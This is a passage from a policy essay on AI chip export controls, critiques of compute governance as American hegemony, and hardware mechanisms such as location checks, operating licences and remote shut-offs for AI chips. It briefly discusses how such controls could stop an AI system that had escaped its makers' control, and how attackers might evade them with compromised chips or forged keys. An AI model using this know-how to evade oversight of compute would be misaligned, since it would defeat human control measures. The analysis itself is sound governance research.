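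Beijing has used much the same language since. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's foreign ministry claimed equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, and opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". In 2025, the commerce ministry opened an investigation into American chip measures, which it described as containment and suppression (*MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Initiation of an Anti-Discrimination Investigation*). After the November 2026 rule on rented chips, a foreign ministry spokesman complained of economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

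China's complaint differs somewhat from the hegemony critique because China objects to the use of national security, not AI safety, as a pretext. Its 2023 initiative even calls for testing AI systems according to their level of risk. China has also used such pressure itself, retaliating by restricting American access to critical minerals and rare earths, according to The Wire China.

### Where the 2022 controls came from

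Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, gives the fullest account of the controls' intellectual origins in an essay for The Cairo Review, tracing them to two ideas. The first is compute governance, which began among people who worried about AI in general. Triolo mentions the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that highlighted compute as a key factor. The second is the choke point, a scarce input that one state can deny to another. On his account, a general concern about misuse narrowed to a concern about China in 2021 and 2022, and the controls of October 2022 followed.

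Some of the personal connections are documented. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarises reporting by the magazine WIRED that traced the key work to several people who had overlapped at the research group CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Two others, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, became technology advisers in the White House. CSET was funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet had no obvious reason to exaggerate the foundation's influence.

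Shared employers and funders show who could reach officials but not which argument persuaded them. Most of the other evidence points to rivalry with China. Buchanan, who had written about an "AI triad" of data, algorithms and compute, made an argument about national power. According to *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), he argued that compute gave the United States a durable advantage because so few places make advanced chips and governments can control their export. In 2021, a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in a report that warned of China's progress. Sullivan set out the administration's thinking in September 2022 at a summit held by another of Schmidt's organisations. He described advances in computing as a source of economic growth and military modernisation (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks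 by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). According to TIME, the Biden administration was intensifying a policy that had begun in Trump's first term.

The link to Bostrom is even weaker, because his quoted view is nearly the opposite of a choke-point theory. Triolo quotes him in a footnote as thinking that a small group was more likely to gain a large advantage through an algorithmic breakthrough than by controlling most of the world's computing power.

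The background section of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the controls by citing China's military modernisation, its weapons of mass destruction and its surveillance of citizens. It does not mention accidents or loss of control over AI. BIS had linked four of the 28 Chinese organisations that the rule singled out to supercomputers it believed were in use for nuclear explosive work. Triolo thinks the military reasons are mostly mistaken, since the companies that build China's best models are civilian. BIS, however, argues that Beijing deliberately mixes civilian and military research, so an exporter often cannot tell which kind a chip will serve. Whether or not this justifies restricting a whole country, which is open to doubt, it is not an argument about AI safety.

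The claim about origins is more convincing for the later rules. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a month after the first controls. According to Transformer, senior officials then became worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They took up an idea Bostrom had discussed years before, that whoever built AGI first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else. Triolo sees the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 as a product of compute governance. The rule's text partly supports him, since it used the amount of training compute to decide which models' weights to restrict.

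The change is clearest in Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In 2017, as Triolo recalls, he warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". In a late 2024 essay, he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI, partly by blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips, until those adversaries were better off accepting the coalition's terms. He may have been sincere both times, and may think a race was coming anyway. But critics are right that some prominent people in AI safety came to favour American primacy.

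Safety researchers helped introduce policymakers in Washington to the idea of using chips as leverage, and some later argued for using that leverage against China. They did not supply the official justification for the 2022 export controls.

### Calling it an emergency

Critics often describe what happened as "securitisation". The term comes from a school of international relations whose standard text is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. They argued that people who call something a security issue are presenting it as an existential threat to something that must survive, such as a state or a nation, and thereby claiming the right to set aside the normal rules of politics. The attempt succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. They deliberately left open whether the threat was real, so calling an argument securitisation does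 not imply that the threat is exaggerated.

Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that institutions in rich northern countries have done most of the work of framing AI as a security issue, and have defined safety in terms of existential risk and keeping up with the frontier. The "LLM mirage" in their title (LLM stands for large language model) is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute went into it. They think this belief appeals to governments because it lets them count chips instead of addressing the harder question of harmful uses.

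The 2022 controls fit part of this account very well. BIS restricted chipmaking equipment without first seeking public comments, citing an urgent need to counter China's actions. The restrictions took effect on 7 October, six days before the rule appeared in the official gazette, and the public then had until 12 December to comment. The audience accepted this readily, with both parties in Congress welcoming the controls. But BIS was defending American national security against a threat it described as coming from China's government and armed forces. If this was securitisation, the emergency was China and had little to do with runaway AI.

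Gupta and Reddie's examples also count mainly against the military rationale. Ukraine's army uses small models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on cheap Nvidia modules roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Someone in China has compiled a dataset for training a model to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither project needs a chip anywhere near the export limits. These examples weaken the government's justification for the policy, which was China's military modernisation. They matter much less to people who fear losing control of the most capable systems, because developers still need enormous training runs to build those. The hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, show that Gupta and Reddie also underrate what large models can do as weapons.

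Critics who make this charge are more convincing when they describe what happens if nobody defines the threat. When the Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited the burden on American industry and the damage to diplomacy, but did not discuss whether the risks of misuse had changed. The US government also lets Nvidia sell H200s to China in return for a share of the revenue, so it probably does not regard the threat as existential.

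Gupta and Reddie would regulate AI according to what it can do. They would count a system of any size as a weapon if somebody intended to use it to cause harm or gain an advantage in a conflict, or if tests showed that it could readily be used that way. A system that designs nerve agents would qualify, but a crop-monitoring model that needed extensive retraining to find military targets would not. This definition is better than a compute threshold, though harder to apply before a model exists. It does little to answer their complaint about northern institutions, however, because they would have an American agency, CAISI, design the tests, and the Commerce Department would use the results to set its export thresholds.

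The complaint about who defines the danger applies more to poorer countries than to China. Chinese researchers took part in a 2025 meeting in Singapore that set priorities for AI safety research, and China presented its own network of safety institutes that year. Triolo, who blames the safety movement for much of the present hostility, acknowledges that most of its prominent figures want Chinese organisations to take part. The other governments he lists at the Singapore meeting were all from wealthy countries, namely Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

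American officials sometimes use the word "safety" as the critics expect. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for more international cooperation on AI. According to Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". His department and the National Security Council later wrote the November rule on rented chips, as BIS disclosed when it issued the rule.

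More often, though, the people who talk most about beating China have used that goal to argue against safety rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that a country must give up oversight of AI to stay ahead. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI warned that the US would lose the race without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law. Opponents of a Californian bill that would have required companies to test powerful models before release told voters that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its proposals for Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. Advocates of American dominance would have little reason to fight AI safety if it were mainly a cover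 for that dominance.

### Who ends up renting

A country with few AI chips can still use AI, but it has to rent computing power or buy finished services from abroad. Gupta and Reddie argue that compute thresholds and tiered export rules push countries in the global South (mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America) into this position and keep them there. For these countries, "security through scarcity" amounts to enforced underdevelopment. It also fails to protect their people from the AI systems most likely to hurt them now, such as imported surveillance tools and biometric checks that wrongly exclude people from services, because those systems don't need frontier chips.

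Computing power is concentrated in a few countries and companies. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the AI supercomputers in their dataset, and China 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. They are also based on location, and American companies own some of the machines in other countries. The New York Times, drawing on data from Oxford researchers, reported in 2025 that only 32 countries had AI data centres, and that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of those that other organisations use. Wang and Jiang, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, add that the same few countries and companies dominate standard-setting.

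The export controls cannot have caused most of this. Before 2025 they did not restrict chip imports in most of the world, and BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, whose quotas are Gupta and Reddie's main example. The cost of chips explains more. At about $25,000 each, the price implied by Burga's figures, the 100,000 chips used in the 29-day training run would cost $2.5 billion, excluding buildings and electricity.

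Compute thresholds are an even less likely cause. A laboratory with 100 such chips would have to run them continuously for almost eight years to reach 10²⁵ operations, so a regulation that starts at that level places no burden on it. Large companies covered by a threshold will find the paperwork easier than a similarly ambitious newcomer would, but few poorer countries have such a newcomer.

The distributive claim has better support in the November 2026 rule. According to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026), the rule's licence requirement for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries exempts companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the seller files certain reports. BIS has a sensible reason for this exemption, since it can investigate and punish an American parent more easily. But a Malaysian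 company still needs a foreign government's permission to own the chips, while an American competitor can open a data centre in Malaysia and rent them out without it. The 2022 rule contained a similar preference. BIS would consider sales of chipmaking equipment to American and allied companies' factories in China case by case, but would normally refuse sales to Chinese companies' factories.

The Trump administration is open about its commercial aims. When BIS announced the November rule, it promised to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, cloud services and models. Phenomenal World (2025) describes these aims as "imperial ambitions". That seems too strong for a sales campaign that governments can turn down, though fewer can realistically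 do so as the alternatives narrow. The campaign also differs from a policy of scarcity, because Washington now wants most countries to have more American chips and services, but those countries would depend on American companies under either policy.

The export rules thus reinforce an existing dependence and shift it towards American companies. Officials justify the rules on grounds of security and trade, and have not needed an argument about AI safety.

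### Leverage over chips already sold

In "Weaponized Interdependence", published in *International Security* in 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman observed that global networks, such as those for payments and internet traffic, tend to run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they called the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they called the chokepoint effect. One of their examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, which was founded to send payment instructions faster. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

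Verification and enforcement on AI chips correspond closely to these two effects. A location or workload check lets somebody monitor the user, and an operating licence lets somebody cut the user off. Export controls already give the United States a choke point, but only at the moment of sale. If a national research centre had spent $25 million on 1,000 chips and its government then fell out with Washington, an export ban would stop the centre from buying more, but it could keep using its existing chips for years. If those chips needed a new key from an American agency every three months, the whole centre could be idle within three months.

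*The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra's 2024 essay for an Oxford journal of international affairs, makes the fullest case against creating such a power. Vipra expects function creep, the gradual use of a tool for purposes that nobody mentioned when introducing it. Police forces, for instance, may acquire facial recognition to find missing children and then use it for mass surveillance. A government that could monitor and stop AI chips might begin with dangerous training runs and move on to whatever it found inconvenient, including the competitors of companies it favoured. The United States could also impose the feature worldwide by itself, through the foreign direct product rule, because every advanced AI chip depends on American technology at some stage. Other countries could not check whether it was making unmonitored chips for itself or had kept a backdoor into the monitoring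 system.

This claim is the hardest of the four to answer, because it does not depend on anybody's motives. An official who controls the keys has the same leverage whether well-meaning or cynical, and will eventually hand it to a successor. American governments also seem willing to use chips as leverage over third countries. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system.

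The claim is much stronger against enforcement than against verification. A ping shows the sender roughly where a chip is and that it is switched on, which a government could often work out from purchase records and satellite images. A workload check could reveal much more, but it too leaves the owner's chips running. Current American export rules do not require a shut-off feature. The leverage also depends on a single government holding the keys. The FlexHEG design would let several states share control over updates, and other proposals would have regional bodies do the checking.

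Vipra doubts that technology can solve this, because research on international relations suggests that trust has to come before an agreement and cannot result from it. That is too pessimistic as a general rule. The United States and the Soviet Union hardly trusted each other in 1987, yet they agreed to inspect each other's missile sites. However, monitoring that the United States imposed on everyone else would not be mutual, and it is difficult to see why it would make anyone more trusting.

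Vipra also expects the countries under pressure to develop their own chips, which would defeat the original purpose of the controls but leave the surveillance powers in place. China is trying to, although its output is still small. Malaysia and Brazil could not do so on a similar scale. A remote shut-off aimed at China might therefore give Washington the most power over countries it never regarded as a threat.

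### If the danger is real anyway

Powerful states can use a true claim as easily as a false one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty benefits the existing nuclear powers, but that doesn't make nuclear weapons less dangerous. To refute AI safety arguments, a critic would have to show that developers can keep very capable systems under control, or that nobody could use them to do great harm. None of the four claims bears on either question.

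When someone profits from a claim about danger, the claim needs independent support, such as tests of what the models can do. According to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The spread of dangerous AI is a worry for poorer countries too. Abiri, who is critical of the race with China, expects frontier models to be able to guide modestly funded groups through the design and release of a biological weapon. An epidemic would probably be worst where hospitals are weakest, and banks or power companies with few security engineers would be slow to repair their software after an AI-assisted attack. Poorer countries therefore have good reason to want limits on dangerous AI. But an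 American model could harm them as much as a Chinese one, so they have no special reason to want those limits only for China, or to leave the decisions to BIS. Zilan Qian's respondent conceded much the same about Chinese researchers.

Some versions of compute governance would restrain the United States more than any other country, though the critics tend to treat it as a single American project. A ceiling on training runs, such as the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, would restrict American companies first, because they have most of the large clusters. Triolo's recommendations overlap with what many safety researchers want. He calls for talks between Washington and Beijing about AGI, a revival of the international safety summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and a place for Chinese companies in the industry's safety forum. He also wants all developers to publish their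 models' weights, which is harder to reconcile with any limit on dangerous AI.

The hegemony critique therefore does not refute the case for limiting dangerous AI. It is a strong objection to concluding that, because the technology is dangerous, the United States should decide who may use it. The objection is strongest where American agencies would hold the keys to other countries' chips. Critics can also point out that the ceiling on American training runs is still a proposal, while the licence requirements for Malaysia and Brazil are already in force.

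## Which chip features each purpose needs

Most of the chip features that would catch a smuggler would do little to reassure a rival government. Yet people who propose hardware-enabled mechanisms often expect one set of features to serve both safety and export enforcement. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), for example, recommends putting them in all leading AI chips, to enforce American export controls first and international agreements later. If one set can serve both purposes, a safety campaigner can support the features on national-security grounds now and wait for the treaty.

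Aarne and Petrie (2025), who helped to design FlexHEG and hope it will be useful for both purposes, acknowledge in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a mechanism "need not be internationally trustworthy" if a country uses it only to enforce its own export controls. US controls on China, for example, require only the US government to believe the results, not the Chinese government. They add that some openness would still be good for trade. Under a treaty, each side has to believe results about the other, even when the other side made the hardware.

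| | Keeping chips from a rival | Checking a training limit between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must know | Where each chip is and who has it | What the chips computed, and how much |
| Which chips the feature must cover | Exported chips, or only those going to risky buyers | All large clusters, including those at home |
| Who must trust the result | The exporting government | Governments that distrust each other |
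| Whether the design must be open | No | Yes, or the rivals must design it together |
| Whether software suffices | Often, for location checks and simple operating licences | Rarely; most schemes need new chips or added devices |

The biggest practical difference is probably which chips need the feature. For export enforcement, Aarne and Petrie describe a minimal version that puts it only on chips going to untrusted buyers or countries. A training limit that covered only those chips would be close to useless, because anyone willing to break it would train on other chips. Most of the largest known clusters are in the United States, and many of their chips have never needed an export licence.

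The designs also differ in how much of them can remain secret. BIS can accept a security feature whose details only Nvidia knows if BIS has tested the feature or trusts the company. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) calls for FlexHEG to be fully open source so that every party to an agreement can audit it.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, finds that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware. For rules on what happens in data centres, it describes a scheme with purpose-built verification devices at each site and one data centre, checked by both sides, that could run computations without exposing anyone's secrets. The paper estimates that this could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Adding a location check to Nvidia's firmware would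 accomplish very little of that work.

The table doesn't show how much failure each purpose can tolerate. Hendrycks and colleagues want chips that lock themselves after crossing a forbidden border, and they accept imperfect security because the aim is to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. If attackers could break the lock on one chip in ten, export enforcement would still be very effective, since nine in ten smuggled chips would be useless. But if a treaty covered a million chips, the same failure rate would leave 100,000 unlocked, enough for the 29-day training run described earlier. Some violations need far fewer chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that a single compromised device may be enough to take a powerful model's weights out of the protected system.

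### The operating licence

The operating licence is the feature that most plausibly serves both purposes. CNAS and RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published designs for it ten days apart in January 2024.

The CNAS design centres on a security module, a small protected circuit that would be built into every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from working unless the chip had approved, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence key. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the key periodically. CNAS gives two reasons for refusing renewal: the owner obtained the chip in breach of export rules, or the user will not take part in a legally required verification process. The first reason concerns export enforcement, while the second could be part of a safety regime.

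RAND's purpose was narrower than that of CNAS, which wanted a general platform that could carry out many policies, some of them not yet written. The subtitle of RAND's paper shows that it was looking for technical features that would justify exempting chips from two export-control categories. The abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, mentions policy objectives related to export controls and two mechanisms for limiting the use of American-designed chips. Both mechanisms are specific restrictions, and neither requires an outsider to inspect anybody's code or data.

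One of RAND's mechanisms is the operating licence, which O'Gara and colleagues, including the RAND paper's first author, Gabriel Kulp, divide into the key, a meter and a throttle. The meter can count almost any indicator of use, such as time, energy, arithmetic operations or data sent to memory. The throttle cuts the chip's performance when the allowance runs out. In RAND's version, according to Ansari, the chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal speed. At that speed the 29-day run would take almost eight years.

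RAND's other mechanism, the Fixed Set, limits which chips can work together. The manufacturer groups chips into pods, and chips exchange data quickly within a pod but only slowly with anything outside it. A buyer could use each pod for modest jobs but would struggle to combine many pods into a supercomputer. Ansari traces a similar idea, with a limit of less than one gigabyte per second outside the pod, to a request for comments from BIS. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker may not have to break every chip, because a few compromised ones could pass training results from pod to pod. Breaking an operating licence, by contrast, gains the attacker only one chip at a time, unless the attack works by software alone.

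Narrow mechanisms reveal little about the user's work, and their simple circuits give an attacker fewer places to start. They are also easier to explain to a customer who fears a back door. But a mechanism that discloses nothing about the computation cannot verify that a training run stayed within a limit, so RAND's cautious designs are better suited to export control than to a treaty.

### From signature to expiry

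The most detailed early design comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. Despite the title, its abstract begins with preventing the unregulated training of dangerous models. Petrie meters clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work, because every AI chip can already count them. The system works like this:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number and asks for a licence. An email would do.
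2. The regulator writes a small file containing that number, a serial number for the licence and an allowance, for example 10¹⁵ clock cycles. The regulator signs the file with a secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware. It also checks that the file names this chip and that the serial number is higher than any it has accepted before.
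4. The chip records the serial number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts, unless the owner has loaded another valid licence.

An allowance of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts a little under six days at two billion cycles a second. The 29-day run would therefore take five licences per chip, or half a million for the cluster.

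Letting a licence lapse works better than sending a shut-off command because, as Petrie explains in a later paper, a command cannot reliably reach a chip that somebody has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Unplugging the network cable defeats a location check, but a chip that needs a licence would still stop when its allowance ran out.

The length of the allowance depends on the purpose. A month would probably be enough for export enforcement, since a smuggled chip that works for a few extra weeks is a small loss. Stopping a forbidden training run requires an allowance of days. Stopping an AI system that had escaped its makers' control would require an allowance of hours, and every data centre would then depend on the regulator's servers almost continuously.

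Existing chips may not support short licences. They can permanently record the serial numbers of used licences by blowing tiny fuses, but Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of spare fuses remain. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and used one per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. Owners could also stockpile licences before a shutdown, so Petrie suggests issuing new ones only after the chip has attested that it has used the old ones.

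He estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. The firmware would still be open to physical attack by someone with good equipment. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes spreading thousands of independent security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a small, essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and stops it when the block's own allowance reaches zero. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about half a per cent to the transistor count of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100.

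In this version each block also generates a random number, and the regulator's licence is valid only for that number. Nobody can reuse an old licence, and the chip does not need to keep a permanent record of licences. The block holds only the regulator's public key, so there is no secret on the chip to steal. (Petrie also sketches other types of block, in case somebody breaks the cryptography.)

This design is persuasive on paper, but Ansari's April 2026 survey cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip governance mechanisms. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a processor. It shows that customers will accept a chip with locked functions, at least when they know the price, but Intel did not have to design it to withstand a hostile government.

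Location verification is further along than operating licences. It has been demonstrated on the H100, and Nvidia has its own software for it, while no manufacturer has announced an operating licence for AI chips. Nvidia opposes hardwired kill switches, which it calls "a permanent flaw beyond user control", and distinguishes them from optional software that the customer controls.

### Who signs

The policy the lock enforces depends on who holds the key that signs the licences. Petrie leaves open who should issue them, but mentions domestic regulators and the parties to an international agreement as possibilities. He advises against letting manufacturers decide, because they might hesitate to refuse their customers.

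If the Commerce Department holds the lock, it can enforce an export ban. The department renews licences for chips that are where their owners promised to keep them and lets the others expire. It needs to know little more than each chip's location and owner. Chips that never leave the United States do not need the lock.

A domestic safety regulator could control the lock instead, and require it on every large cluster in the country. It would renew the licences of developers who had reported their training runs and completed the required tests. A company would have to satisfy the regulator before training a larger model in Texas, and also in Malaysia if the rules covered American companies' sites abroad. This would not need China's consent or affect China's own chips.

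A treaty would require several governments to share control. Petrie suggests that each licence could require signatures from, say, two-thirds of the approved regulators. With nine governments and a six-signature rule, no single country could shut down another's data centres, but any four could do so by withholding their signatures. Requiring unanimity would be much worse, because any one of the nine could then stop everybody's chips by not signing. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen if a government fails to reply.

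Descriptions of the lock have also changed. In January 2024, CNAS called export enforcement an especially promising near-term use. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* presented the same proposal as the ultimate kill switch for AI systems. Both descriptions are accurate, but the lock would protect people from a runaway system only if whoever held the key had the authority to use it on the company that built the system.

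### An oversized run in an approved data centre

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit training runs to 10²⁵ operations. A subsidiary of an American company owns a data centre in southern Malaysia with 100,000 chips. It has every permission BIS requires, and all its chips pass location checks. It then trains a model for 29 days using 10²⁶ operations, ten times the limit.

A landmark in Singapore that pings each chip once an hour collects about 70 million signed replies during the run. All of them arrive on time with the right signatures. The location check correctly finds nothing wrong, because the chips are where they should be.

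Other export-enforcement methods would not expose or prevent the forbidden run either. The registry shows the right owner, and if BIS asks for randomly chosen chips, the company can send them. A background check finds an American parent that is on no sanctions list. Audits of what cloud companies supply to their customers might have revealed the run, but this company is training its own model and has no customer to report. If the chips needed operating licences and the Commerce Department issued them based on location and ownership, it would license all half a million chips used in the run.

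RAND's Fixed Set is the only export feature that could hinder the company's training. If BIS had approved only small pods, the company would have had to train across slow connections between them. But an approved buyer building a large data centre would presumably have obtained approval for large pods.

The features designed for a treaty, by contrast, could expose the run or stop it. Shavit's snapshots would give inspectors evidence of a run that the company could not show was within the limit. A FlexHEG device would count past 10²⁵ operations on the third day and could stop the chips then, if the parties had chosen to use it for enforcement.

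An operating licence could help here, but only if combined with a count. The meter in Petrie's design measures how long a chip has worked, whatever the work was. A regulator with no other information could keep the company under the limit only by rationing chip time. All 100,000 chips would use up the ration in less than three days, and after that they could not serve customers. The regulator could more sensibly renew each licence only after the company had proved that no run was over the limit. With six-day licences, the chips would stop at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is twice the limit. With daily licences, they would stop about 4 per cent above the limit.

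Suppose that a smuggler takes 1,000 of these chips to Shanghai and rents them to a weather service. The location check flags the chips as soon as they fail to answer in time. A workload check does not flag them, because weather forecasting is allowed and 1,000 chips would need 289 days of continuous training to reach the limit. The export authorities have therefore caught a violation, while the treaty's inspectors would at most ask for the registry to be updated.

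### What carries over to a treaty

Chip identity carries over best from one purpose to the other. A location check works only if each chip has its own secret key, and a chip that can use its key to sign a reply to a landmark can also sign a snapshot of a model's weights or a count of operations. Firmware attestation is equally useful for both purposes. Before BIS could rely on an operating licence, it would need to know that the owner had not reinstalled an older firmware version that lacks the lock. A treaty inspector would want the same assurance about the software that counts operations.

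Registries are also useful for international agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for such agreements. Seven include a registry of where chips are, but only three include operating licences in firmware. Aarne and Petrie explain that a registry would help inspectors look for tampering, and would help governments identify whom to punish for a violation and notice if an owner was stockpiling chips that lack the devices. Location checks would supplement inspections by confirming between visits that nobody had moved the chips.

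A registry that BIS built for exports would be a good start for this, but it would omit chips that stayed in the United States and those that Huawei makes in China. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, which they expect to have high coverage because a few large companies own most of the chips. They also want inspectors to visit chip factories and check the machines inside. BIS does not need to inspect Nvidia's suppliers for secret production, because it does not suspect them of working for the other side.

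Export controls have also provided practice in defining which chips to cover. Aarne and Petrie judge that BIS's revised definition of October 2023 covered the right chips so well that buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling. Treaty negotiators would not adopt the American definition unchanged, but they would at least know that a workable one is possible.

Export enforcement treats the chip's owner as a suspect and trusts its manufacturer, but under a treaty, China would have to suspect Nvidia as well as Nvidia's customers. A signature proves only that someone with the secret key signed the statement, so a manufacturer that had kept copies of the keys could forge a clean record for any chip it had sold.

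Security features developed for commercial use are a poor substitute for a design that rivals have examined. Aarne and Petrie point out that manufacturers rush to release new chips, that most buyers cannot judge a chip's security, and that the protective circuits are often hard to separate from the company's other secrets. Even publishing the design may not be enough, because experts can miss a subtle weakness. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. Baker and colleagues warn that states may have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

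Rivals would also have to watch the chips being made. Aarne and Petrie suggest inspectors in the factories, independent testing and detailed scans of about one finished device in a thousand. Scanning at that rate would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch with 1,000 sabotaged devices, and about a 10 per cent chance of catching one with 100. Sampling therefore protects against a plan to sabotage enough chips for a large training run, but much less against someone who needs only one bad device to steal a model. An export authority that trusts its own manufacturers has no reason to pay for these checks.

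Some design choices made for export enforcement could hinder a treaty. In Petrie's firmware version of the operating licence, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so Nvidia could transfer authority from the Commerce Department to a group of governments with an update. A rival would worry that Nvidia could transfer it back the same way. The more secure 2025 version has the key permanently wired into each block, so no one can change it. Designers who expected a treaty could wire in several governments' keys from the start. If they wired in only the Commerce Department's, a treaty body would need the department to sign every licence as long as those chips were in use.

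## How the export-control purpose shaped the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act offers a test of the idea that safety campaigners can support chip features on national-security grounds now and use them for safety later. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the bill in May 2025 to stop people from diverting American AI chips, and House members have since rewritten it several times. If the idea is right, the features most useful for safety should have survived the rewriting. Most did not, although the wish to stop smuggling explains only some of the losses.

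### The first version

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) had two stages. The first would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, before anyone exported them or passed them on abroad. Licence holders would also have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been the target of tampering.

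The second stage was more open-ended. The Secretary of Commerce, in coordination with the Secretary of Defense, would have had a year to study what other mechanisms the chips should have. The study had to cover resistance to tampering, workload verification, and methods to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which presumably means slowing them down or shutting them off. Commerce would then have had two years to require whichever mechanisms it had found appropriate, whether to enforce export law or to achieve any national-security or foreign-policy objective it thought fit.

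Safety advocates had some reason to like this. Limiting training runs by agreement with China would be a foreign-policy objective, and such an agreement would need workload verification more than any other feature. But anyone who shares Vipra's fear of function creep had just as much reason to worry, because Commerce could have added a shut-off to every newly exported chip for almost any purpose.

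Even so, the bill's statement of aims begins with making American technology the foundation of the world's AI, then moves on to diversion and theft. The bill was not aimed at dangerous AI, and the statement does not mention limits on training or loss of control over a model. The requirements also applied only to chips going abroad, so workload verification could have covered a data centre in Malaysia but not one in Texas.

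### What the House changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an "amendment in the nature of a substitute" (ANS) dated 15 July, proposed replacing the whole bill. It added a finding that diversion, particularly to China, threatens national security. The original bill had not mentioned China by name.

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version of the bill, reportedly by 42 votes to 0. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes this version's main requirement, which is that exported chips have a mechanism that reliably shows whether somebody has illegally diverted them to a "destination of concern". That term covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce adds.

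In June, Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The March version had required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's version requires verification only to the extent consistent with recommendations that the Commerce Department would write in the first 210 days, so the department would largely set its own standard.

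| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What chips need | Location verification | Location verification, or audits or company certifications in its place | A reliable check for diversion, which may be an audit or a company's attestation |
| Reports of suspected diversion or tampering | Compulsory | Compulsory | At Commerce's discretion |
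| Study of workload verification | Yes | Apparently dropped | No |
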